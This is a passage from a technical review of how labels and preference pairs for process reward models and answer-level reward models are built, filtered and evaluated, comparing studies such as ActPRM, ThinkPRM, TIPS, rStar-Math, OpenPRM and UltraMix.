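The team ranked solutions within each source and kept the same top share of each. The table compares the selected subsets with random ones:

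| Share kept | InternVL, random | InternVL, selected | Qwen, random | Qwen, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 35% | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

The abstract's claim that 10% of the data is enough to reach full performance holds only for InternVL. The Qwen model was still 0.9 points short at 10% and reached full performance at about 25%. Selection matters most when the budget is small. With half the data, it added only a point for one model and half a point for the other.

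Favouring mixed solutions contributes more to the score's performance than favouring reliable ones. At 25% with InternVL, choosing by reliability alone gave 62.8, below the random draw, probably because it favours easy solutions with few mistakes. Putting mixed solutions first gave 64.7, only 0.8 points below the full score. Changing $\alpha$ to 0.02 or 0.08 lowered the result by about 0.6 points, so the gain from adding reliability is barely larger than the effect of tuning a constant.

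Best-of-16 selection gives somewhat stronger support. InternVL's average accuracy over four benchmarks was 32.5% without a PRM, 37.0% with the PRM trained on all the data, 37.1% with the one trained on the random quarter and 38.4% with the one trained on the selected quarter.

Leaving out doubtful positives also worked better than relabelling them. When the team required at least three successes for a positive label on the full dataset, F1 fell from 65.1 to 63.0 for InternVL and from 65.6 to 62.7 for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues also found that stricter cut-offs lowered F1.

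With InternVL, the selected 10% reached full performance after only 50 training updates, compared with about 1,100 for the full set. But the completer had already generated about 51 million continuations to produce the scores. For a team starting without labels, generating those continuations is likely to take more compute than the training itself.

### How well the theory explains the plateau

The paper models a PRM as a logistic regression on a fixed representation of each step. After $T$ updates on $N$ labelled steps, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

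$$\frac{C_{\text{data}}}{\sqrt N}+\frac{C_{\text{opt}}}{\sqrt T}.$$

The first term comes from having too few examples and the second from making too few updates. The constants depend on the problem, and label noise raises $C_{\text{opt}}$ because it makes each update more erratic. The team argues that with 3 million steps the first term is already small, so noisy updates are the main problem and more data helps little.

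This explanation has a gap, because a single pass over a quarter of the data also makes only a quarter of the updates, so both terms double. The team replies that the error with full data is so small that doubling it doesn't matter, but they don't estimate the constants. The bound also treats label noise as random, so it leaves out completers' systematic errors.

A second part of the theory asks which steps are most informative. Let $q$ be the ideal model's probability that a step is correct and $\phi$ the step's representation. With clean labels, the expected squared size of the gradient at the ideal model is $q(1-q)\lVert\phi\rVert^2$. If each label flips at random with probability $e$, it becomes

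$$\big((1-4e)\,q(1-q)+e\big)\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

Omitting the factor $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, the clean value for $q=0.9$ is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. With $e=0.2$, it rises to $0.2\times0.09+0.2=0.218$. The paper treats the first term as signal and the added $e$ as noise, and concludes that the best steps are both uncertain and reliably labelled.

However, the coefficient $1-4e$ turns negative once $e$ exceeds 0.25, and an amount of signal can't be negative. The problem is that the formula measures the gradient's size, not its usefulness. In the example, 74% of the noisy labels are positive, so on average the gradients pull the model's correct estimate of 0.9 down towards 0.74, and the rest is random scatter.

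Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely an observation determines a parameter, is a better guide to a label's value than the gradient. When a fifth of the labels flip, the gradient more than doubles, but Fisher information falls from 0.09 to about 0.015 in the same units, even if the trainer knows the flip rate. Fisher information is also highest for uncertain steps with reliable labels, so the paper's practical advice still holds.

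The link between this theory and the score is looser. A solution with three obviously correct steps and three obviously wrong ones has the maximum $p(1-p)$, although no single step in it is uncertain. A simpler explanation for the success of mixed solutions is that they supply negative labels, which are scarce. The theory's definition of reliability is also flawed. Under that definition, a step is reliable if the completer's true success rate from there is high enough, so a mistake that the completer nearly always repairs would qualify.

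### Paying only for the labels a PRM is unsure about

Active learning selects which solutions to label. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the PRM itself to make this selection. Their PRM, ActPRM, has many output heads on one shared network, and each head separately estimates the probability that a step is correct. Performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32.

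The PRM checks each new solution up to the first step it predicts is wrong. It selects the solution for labelling if, at any of these steps, the heads' average lies between 0.05 and 0.95 or their standard deviation exceeds 0.005. For example, a step with an average of 0.80 would be enough, but one with an average of 0.98 and a deviation of 0.002 wouldn't. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model used as an LLM judge, labels the selected solutions, and the PRM trains only on those.

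In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, the same as training on all of them and 3.3 points higher than training on a random half. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 68.0. Duan and colleagues chose ActPRM's two thresholds from 12 combinations based on ProcessBench results, which inflates the chosen combination's score, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

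They then applied the method to 1,061,763 unlabelled solutions. The PRM selected 563,030 of these (53%) for labelling and scored 75.0 after training on them. The Qwen PRM of the same size, trained with consensus filtering, had scored 73.5. Training the Qwen PRM further on the new data raised its score to 76.0.

Duan and colleagues estimate that labelling for ActPRM required 6% as many generated tokens as consensus filtering. Having the judge label the whole pool would have required about 11%, so most of the saving comes from not running Monte Carlo continuations rather than from active learning.

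To separate the effect of selection from the quality of the pool, the team trained on 256,000 of the solutions the PRM had chosen and, separately, on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The chosen solutions gave consistently better results. They also had a higher training loss, which the team takes as evidence that they were more informative. Harder solutions would raise the loss, but so would more labelling mistakes, and the judge is less accurate on hard problems.

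QwQ-32B scored 81.6 on ProcessBench, 6.6 points above the PRM trained on its labels, so those labels may contain few mistakes. Active learning reduces the number of calls to the labeller, but it doesn't correct the labeller's mistakes.

It also misses mistakes that the PRM confidently accepts. If the PRM is confident that 36 minus 6 is 32 in the problem about Maria's eggs, that solution will never be selected for labelling. The heads share a network, so they may well all make the same mistake. Han and colleagues look for errors where uncertainty jumps, so their method could similarly miss a mistake made confidently near the start and label it correct.

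### A thousand written checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, reduced the number of labels much further by training models that already reason well. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a critique of each step before giving its verdict. To make training examples, they had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept a check only if all its step verdicts matched the human labels. They also dropped checks that were badly formatted or too long, and stopped once they had 1,000.

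Those 1,000 examples contain about 8,100 step labels. The team also trained an ordinary PRM from the same base model on 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, by 8 points when choosing answers to graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on code. The 8,100 figure slightly understates how many human labels ThinkPRM needed, because the filter also used them to reject the checks that failed.

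Much of what ThinkPRM learned may have been how to give a usable verdict. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave no usable answer on more than half of the solutions, often because it repeated itself or ran out of space. After training, this happened about 1% of the time, and its F1 on olympiad problems rose from 5.0 to 76.3. The 14B version scored 72.8 before training and 87.3 after. A thousand examples can teach a format and a habit of checking, but the mathematical ability must come mostly from the base model.

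These F1 scores look higher than those of the Qwen PRMs, but they appear to measure only whether the verifier correctly judges a whole solution right or wrong. The standard ProcessBench measure requires the verifier to find the exact first error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ThinkPRM-14B at 59.1 on that measure. This is close to the 56.5 of the 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels.

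Khalifa and colleagues also directly tested quality against quantity by filtering a larger collection of checks in two ways. Keeping only the checks whose verdict on every step matched the human labels left 65,000, while requiring only that the last verdict match the correctness of the final answer left 128,000. The 1.5B verifier trained on the smaller set guided a search on MATH problems substantially better than the one trained on the larger set.

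The solution about Maria's eggs shows why. Its final answer is right despite a subtraction error, so the looser filter would keep a check that wrongly approves all three steps and discard one that catches the error and ends with the verdict "incorrect".

A thousand examples were enough for ThinkPRM to beat the ordinary PRM, but Khalifa and colleagues found that training on all 65,000 checks further improved answer selection on MATH for both the 1.5B and 14B versions, with some loss in performance outside mathematics. ThinkPRM also costs more to run because it may write up to 8,192 tokens about each solution. A team that scores millions of solutions could soon spend more on checking than it saved on labels.

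### Training without step labels

Later work uses no step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 3,200 solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect overall. Their method, TIPS, has a model write a check, mark every step and then judge the whole solution. The model earns a reward of 1 if the overall judgement is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wrote about the steps. Careful step checks should lead to better overall judgements, so training should reinforce them too.

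A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, up from 60.3 with prompting alone. It beat the 72B Qwen PRM (78.3) and came close to o1-mini (87.9). Writing out the reasoning seems to be essential with so little data. Fan and colleagues also trained two verifiers that derive step scores from overall labels without writing out any reasoning. These verifiers scored 28.6 and 26.7 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions, and only 45.3 and 41.5 when trained on 197,000.

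The paper gives a condition for the method to work. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true overall label, $R$ what the model has worked out before writing and $P_e$ its error rate on overall labels. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R),$$

where $I$ is shared information and $H$ and $H_b$ measure uncertainty. The check must contain information about the steps if the overall label is hard to guess beforehand, the final judgement is usually right, and the step labels largely settle the overall label. The bound doesn't guarantee that the step verdicts the model prints are correct.

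The last condition holds less reliably for agents, which can recover from a bad action or fail after a series of reasonable ones. On a benchmark of agent tasks, TIPS raised the same 4B model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The condition also fails for mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. If the overall label comes from the final answer, a model is rewarded for approving the solution about Maria's eggs, not for rejecting it because of the subtraction error.

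The label-free PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* improved most over a prompted judge on the hardest problems. It still needed a great many solutions for training, which came from PRM800K.

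## How should preference pairs be built?

The two answers in a preference pair should differ clearly in quality and as little as possible in anything else. A reward model learns from whatever differs between them, so even a correctly labelled pair can train it to reward length or tidy formatting. In most experiments, pairs with a wide gap in quality work better, though part of the benefit probably comes from avoiding wrong labels, which are most common on close pairs. For PRMs, good pairs compare candidate steps that continue the same partial solution. Filtering also helps when combining public datasets, but no single filter was enough in the most detailed study.

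### What a reward model learns from one pair

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as the answer's length or whether its arithmetic is right. One training step on the pair loss then changes the weights in proportion to

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r).$$

A feature with the same value in both answers cancels out, but training gives some credit to every feature that differs, whether or not it had anything to do with the label.

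Here are two pairs for the problem about Maria's eggs, both with correct labels:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | Three boxes of 12 make 36 eggs. Taking away the 6 broken ones leaves 30. Shared among five, that is 6 each. | Three boxes of 12 make 36 eggs. Taking away the 6 broken ones leaves 32. Shared among five, that is 6.4 each. |
| Misleading pair | Happy to help! Step 1, count the eggs: 3 × 12 = 36. Step 2, remove the broken ones: 36 − 6 = 30. Step 3, share them out: 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Check: 5 × 6 + 6 = 36. Each neighbour gets 6 eggs. | 36 − 6 = 32, so 6.4 each. |

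The two answers in the good pair differ only in the subtraction and its consequences. In the misleading pair, a reward model can fit the label by preferring the longer answer, the numbered steps or the friendly opening, without learning anything about subtraction.

A few misleading pairs do little harm if others point the opposite way, but the same coincidence running through a whole dataset is a problem. Wang and colleagues found an example while testing *WorldPM* on MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems in which each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. For answers by Claude 3 Haiku, being correct had a correlation of −0.62 with being the longer of the two. If the pairs are otherwise balanced, always picking the shorter answer would be right about 81% of the time. For the other three models, the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.05. The team dropped the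 Haiku pairs from the test, but a reward model trained on such pairs would have learned to prefer short programs.

Checking the labels doesn't catch this problem. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a separate reward model to examine five public preference datasets. The model's scores matched the labels most often on Code-Preference-Pairs, a set of programming answers, but in many of those pairs the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one only added comments.

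### Should the gap in quality be wide or narrow?

The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ in the formula above is one reason to want close pairs. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, the factor is 0.05. If it scores the two answers equally, the factor is 0.5, so the close pair changes the model about ten times as much. Skywork's pipeline similarly fetched most of its new pairs from areas where the reward model was wrong or unsure.

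But close pairs also have the least reliable labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, build their case for wide gaps on this. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who would prefer the chosen answer. If a great many annotators labelled the pair, the average loss would be

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

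Most datasets have only one label per pair, which gives the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The two losses differ by $(1-p)|\Delta|$. Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference over the dataset and arrive at

$$\text{MSE}=\big[\operatorname{Var}(p)+(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The first factor is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little between pairs, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps.

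The last step wrongly treats $p$ and $\Delta$ as independent. In the Bradley-Terry model, $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, so the difference between the losses is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. By this measure, ties would be ideal training data. A simpler argument still supports the advice. A single label on an evenly matched pair is a coin toss, while a label on a pair that splits annotators 95 to 5 is right 95% of the time.

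To test the idea, Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to measure the score gap in every training pair. They then trained new reward models on subsets containing the pairs with the widest gaps, ranging from 40% to 90% of the data, and on random subsets of the same sizes.

The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the test pairs. Like the loss in the *WorldPM* runs, this number can improve when a model merely spreads its scores further apart, so it is weak evidence that the models got better at telling answers apart.

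The stronger evidence comes from using the reward models in reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the resulting chat models' replies with the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the chat models won, with the best subset size in brackets. For the last row, Lin and colleagues trained the answering model directly on the pairs with DPO.

| Model and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset |
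|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reward model | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B, reward model | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, reward model | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Each figure is based on 512 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly three to four points. Picking the best of several subset sizes inflates both the wide-gap and the random results. The gains of 6 to 11 points over a random subset look real.

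It is less clear that the width of the gap causes them. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched the original labels less than half the time in the 20% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, compared with 83% in the 20% with the widest. Reward models they trained on the narrowest gaps first did worse than guessing. Dropping close pairs from this dataset therefore also drops a large share of the wrong labels, as the work of Wang, Zheng and colleagues on the same data would suggest.

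In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, listed for ICLR 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to separate difficulty from such confounding factors. They note that some earlier studies favour wide gaps and others narrow ones. Their experiments treat the scores of an oracle reward model as the truth. Easier pairs, those with wider gaps, gave better results than harder ones in all three settings they studied: reward model training, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The advantage was largest for small base models and persisted when the gap estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full set.

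If the labels also come from the oracle, wrong labels can't explain this result, so easy pairs seem to help for some reason besides label accuracy. In practice, teams have no oracle and must estimate the gaps with whatever reward model they have. If that model scores long answers higher, selecting for wide gaps could fill the training set with pairs like the misleading one above.

### The vote gaps in *WorldPM*

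Forum votes can measure the gap without a reward model. Wang and colleagues grouped their StackExchange pairs by the difference in net votes and trained a reward model on each group. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the last column is their unweighted average.

| Vote gap | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with a right answer | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
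| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The averages differ by at most a point, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't matter. But from the narrowest gaps to the widest, RewardBench scores rise by 5.3 points and RM-Bench scores fall by 4.1. RM-Bench includes answers with small factual errors inserted, so close pairs may teach finer distinctions, though this is a guess based on four training runs.

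The result contradicts Lin and colleagues less than it seems to, because a vote gap is a poor measure of a quality gap. The gap also depends on how many people read the page. Two replies with 500 and 489 votes are nearly tied, yet their gap of 11 is wider than the gap of 2 between replies with 3 votes and 1. Pairs with a wide vote gap may therefore be only slightly easier than the rest.

### Pairs of steps after the same beginning

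Step-level pairs can hold almost everything constant. If two candidate steps continue the same partial solution, they share any earlier mistakes and quirks of style, so these cancel out in the comparison.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, built a PRM on this principle and called it a process preference model, or PPM. They worked with 747,000 maths problems with known answers and used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching solutions and keeps a running score for every step:

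1. At each point in a solution, a language model proposes several next steps, each with a piece of Python code. The search keeps only candidates whose code runs.
2. The search follows one candidate after another until it reaches a final answer. A right answer adds 1 to the total of every step on the path, and a wrong one subtracts 1.
3. A step's value is its total divided by the number of visits. A step that the search visited eight times, with six right answers and two wrong ones, has a value of (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5.
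4. From the candidates after the same beginning, the team takes the two with the highest values that led to a right answer and the two with the lowest values that led to a wrong one. Matching each good step with each bad one gives four pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss.

The last step of a solution needs a different rule because identical reasoning rarely ends in different answers. Here the team pairs complete solutions, matching the two best correct ones with the two worst incorrect ones.

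Ranking steps requires less accurate value estimates than predicting their values does. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time from a sound step and 10% of the time from a bad one. With eight continuations from each, the estimate for the sound step will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. A PRM trained to predict the success rate learns that error, but the bad step will get the higher estimate only about once in 250 comparisons. On a harder problem both rates fall, but the sound step should still have the higher one, so there is no need for one cut-off that suits every problem. Guan and colleagues add that even experts struggle to say which of several correct steps is best, and pairing the highest-valued steps with the lowest-valued ones makes this unnecessary.

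Pairing doesn't help when the model reaches the right answer just as often from a wrong step as from a correct one, because the wrong step can then be labelled good. *o1-Coder* points out that a PRM trained on pairs learns only which step is better, not whether either is acceptable. This matters little for search, which needs to choose a branch, but more for finding the first error in a finished solution.

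The pairing rule does discard some bad data automatically. A pair needs a step that leads to the reference answer, so problems that the search never solves produce no pairs. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the problems their search had never solved and found that 19 had a wrong reference answer.

### What the *rStar-Math* comparison found

Guan and colleagues compared the PPM with a PRM trained with squared error to predict the values themselves. Both guided the same kind of search with the same 7B answering model. A third verifier, a reward model for whole answers, picked the best of several finished solutions.

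| Benchmark | Whole-answer reward model | PRM that predicts values | PPM trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Average | 64.2 | 73.5 | 75.2 |

The PPM beat the value-predicting PRM on all seven benchmarks, but by only 1.7 points on average. The difference on AIME is one problem out of 30. The two models also differ in training data as well as loss. The PPM trains only on the best and worst candidates, so some of its lead may come from leaving out the doubtful steps in the middle. Its larger lead over the whole-answer reward model is weak evidence about the value of pairs, because that model also trained on pairs and had no tree search to guide.

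Better values seem to have mattered more than pairing. Guan and colleagues trained a PPM in each of four rounds and tested all four with the same answering model. The first, based on eight searches per problem, averaged 53.6 on these benchmarks. The second, based on 16, averaged 65.6, and the fourth reached 71.2. They attribute the first PPM's weakness to unreliable values from too few searches. The model that generated the data also changed between rounds, so the number of searches may not explain the whole 12-point gain from the first round to the second. Still, the quality of the estimates clearly mattered even when the PPM was trained on pairs.

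*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) also trains a PRM by comparing steps and attributes much of its method's success to the comparative loss. *MASPRM* (2025), which scores the actions of several cooperating models, removes duplicate candidates and takes up to four from the top and four from the bottom at each point. It keeps at most eight pairs per search tree, because using every possible pair would add many that differ only in formatting. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses pairs of this kind to train the answering model directly, so its results are not evidence about verifiers.

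Step information can also be used to choose which whole answer to prefer. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) compares reward models trained on pairs ranked using step information with ones trained on pairs ranked by result alone. After reinforcement learning, the models trained with step information scored about 5 to 10 points higher on four logic benchmarks. Adding penalties for wrong, irrelevant and superfluous steps led the models to write fewer of them, but they also earned lower scores for useful steps, and accuracy dropped on three of the four benchmarks. This may be because the models had learned to attempt less.

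### Building trees from ordinary answers

Outside mathematics there is usually no known answer to search for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenPRM*, build their trees from finished answers instead. They sample 64 answers to each prompt, split them into sentences and merge sentences that are nearly identical, so that answers with similar openings share a branch. Existing reward models score the whole answers. A sentence's value is the average score of all the answers that pass through it:

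$$V(s)=\frac{1}{|L(s)|}\sum_{k\in L(s)}R_k,$$

where $L(s)$ is the set of those answers and $R_k$ is the score of answer $k$. If three answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 share a sentence, its value is 0.6. Partial answers with higher and lower values then form pairs.

The team trained three models further on these pairs and, separately, on ordinary pairs of whole answers. Scores are RewardBench averages:

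| Starting model | Whole-answer pairs | Tree pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InternRM | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| FsfairX | 87.7 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8 | 87.2 |

Tree pairs scored higher in every comparison, though RewardBench compares whole answers and doesn't test how well a model judges steps. Requiring both members of a pair to share a beginning lowered InternRM's score from 91.1 to 90.8. That drop is too small to count against the shared beginnings in *rStar-Math*, where they also keep the problem's difficulty constant.

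The finished model's scores correlated only 0.05 with answer length, down from 0.37 for InternRM. The team credits the step-level training, but the finished model had also trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons, so the trees may not account for the whole drop. The trees' values also can't be more trustworthy than the reward models that supply the scores. If those reward models overrate confident openings, every answer that begins with a given confident sentence raises that sentence's value.

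### Filtering a mixture of public datasets

A team can also assemble its pairs from existing collections. Djuhera and colleagues did this with five public datasets and used the result to train answering models with DPO. Their findings are therefore about the data and the answering models, and nobody has shown that a reward model would benefit equally.

A 70-billion-parameter model rated the quality and difficulty of every prompt and sorted the prompts by task. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored both answers in each pair. In four of the five datasets, it preferred the chosen answer in only 70–80% of pairs. Dropping the pairs where it did not raised the average score over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points, for all five datasets and both of the main models tested.

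The team then combined the datasets. It kept well-written prompts whose chosen answer had the higher score, then removed duplicates and pairs with low-scoring chosen answers. This left 170,000 pairs. Because the filters had removed too many pairs for some kinds of task, the team put back some maths, code, reasoning and information-seeking pairs, bringing the total to 190,000. The resulting dataset, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five original datasets.

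| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO, label order checked | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Mixture, label order checked only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Mixture, prompt quality checked only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Mixture, prompt quality and tasks, label order unchecked | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Mixture, first version (170,000) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| Mixture, final version (190,000) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

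No single filter made the mixture as good as unfiltered TuluDPO. Checking only the order of the labels did worst, with Llama's accuracy on MATH at 13.8%, compared with 22.7% for TuluDPO. The same check had improved each dataset separately, so the loss probably comes from mixing in weaker sources and upsetting the balance of tasks. The final mixture beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models the team tested.

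For a small team, the second row may be the most useful. Checking the label order in the best single dataset worked as well as the first mixture for Qwen and slightly better for Llama, with far less effort. The final mixture beats it by 1.1 and 1.6 points. Djuhera and colleagues stress how much the last 3,000 added pairs contributed, but the published shares of each source suggest that the mixture also lost about 17,000 UltraFeedback pairs between its first and final versions. TuluDPO, the best single dataset, made up 81% of the final version, so part of the improvement may come from returning to it.

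## Does the answer depend on how the verifier is tested?

Yes, it does. When Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared label sources, the PRM trained on human labels was best at finding wrong steps but slightly worse than PRMs trained on automatic labels at picking right answers. The ranking of preference datasets also changes from one benchmark to another. Neither error-finding scores nor answer-picking scores reliably predict what happens when reinforcement learning optimises a model against the verifier.

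### Picking answers and finding mistakes

In the best-of-8 test, Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Training on Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions gave 65.9%, an LLM judge's labels for the same solutions gave 65.3%, and the human labels of PRM800K gave 64.9%. The order on ProcessBench was the reverse. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, beat all three with 66.2%.

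The gaps are small, though. Monte Carlo labels lead human ones by 1.0 point on average, and about 0.7 of that comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9% against 37.1%. Across the other six, the average lead is under 0.4 points. These results suggest that this test hardly separates the label sources, and they are weak evidence that Monte Carlo labels are the best choice for picking answers.

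A later comparison supports this reading. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the same 7B answering model on three benchmarks, with three random seeds. All ten of the PRMs it tested scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect picker would have reached 69.1%. Six of them also have ProcessBench scores from Zhang and colleagues:

| PRM | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
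| RLHFlow (DeepSeek data) | 60.0 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow (Mistral data) | 60.0 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 60.4 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 60.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen, human labels | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, released 7B | 60.6 | 73.5 |

A 47-point range on one test shrinks to less than a point on the other.

The result also depends on which model writes the answers. Qwen's released 7B PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points with answers from a 7B model but trailed it by 0.3 points with answers from a 72B model. A verifier can improve accuracy more when the answering model is weak. A PRM trained without labels beat majority voting by 6.9 points when it guided the search of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Two datasets could therefore look equally good when tested with a strong answering model but clearly different with a weak one.

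### How an answer checker can win

Best-of-N scores only the final answer. If the flawed solution about Maria's eggs is the only candidate that ends in the correct answer, 6, a PRM that misses the subtraction error can get credit by selecting it, while one that detects the error may select a wrong answer instead. Strictness doesn't lower the score if another candidate reaches 6 by sound steps, so the penalty should be largest on hard problems, where fully sound solutions are rare.

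ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report how often PRMs find the wrong step, averaged over the benchmark's four parts, so seven GSM8K solutions count as much as 259 from Omni-MATH. If every solution counts equally, the detection rates are about 4% for the Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, 33% for the one trained on human labels, 56% for the released 7B PRM and 66% for the 72B one.

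A PRM that misses these errors can score higher on best-of-N than it should. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of solutions from their 7B answering model that reached the right answer. They don't report how often the solutions each PRM picked were flawed, which would directly show how much this inflates the scores.

They found another sign of answer checking in where PRMs put their lowest score. In four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to have the lowest score, the final step would have it in about 14% of seven-step solutions. Whether a solution's overall score is the product of its step scores or their minimum, the lowest one largely determines it, so in these cases the overall score mostly reflects the PRM's assessment of the answer.

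Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to developers' focus on best-of-N, but Monte Carlo labels could produce it even without that focus. The chance of reaching the right answer, which these labels estimate, may decline gradually after a mistake, and it drops to zero once the solution states a wrong answer. A PRM that predicted this chance perfectly would therefore often give its lowest score to the last step of a wrong solution.

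### Multiply, take the minimum or use the last step?

The right way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another has 0.8 for all three steps. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, multiplying them makes sense, and the second solution scores higher, 0.51 to 0.32. If each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so we can use it alone, and the first solution scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8.

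Zhang and colleagues tried all three rules with answers from two models. The table gives average best-of-8 accuracy:

| Answering model and PRM's labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd labels | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| 7B, human labels | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| 7B, consensus-filtered labels | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| 72B, Math-Shepherd labels | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
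| 72B, human labels | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| 72B, consensus-filtered labels | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

With the 7B answering model, human labels do better than Math-Shepherd's under the first two rules and worse under the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the last step for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. However, that rule gave no advantage with the 72B answering model, and it lowered the scores of the two RLHFlow PRMs, which also use Monte Carlo labels. The consensus-filtered PRM leads under every rule, so its lead is more certain than any ranking of the other two.

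### Preference datasets change places too

For reward models that score whole answers, which dataset comes first also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested 39 public preference datasets one at a time. Infinity-Preference scored highest on RewardBench, with 88.1, but only 62.8 on a test of agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena. A set of 100,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena scored highest on the agreement test, with 69.4, but only 74.5 on RewardBench.

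Even the value of pooling datasets depends on the test. On average, the pool did better than nearly all of the 39 single datasets, but on RewardBench alone, 25 of them did better than the pool. A team that tested only on RewardBench could have concluded that adding datasets does harm.

Liu and colleagues also compared RewardBench scores with averages over seven newer benchmarks for 31 leading open reward models. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally scored higher on the newer benchmarks too, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the averages could rise, fall or stay the same. Among the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Their high scores may therefore reflect one recipe that suits this benchmark.

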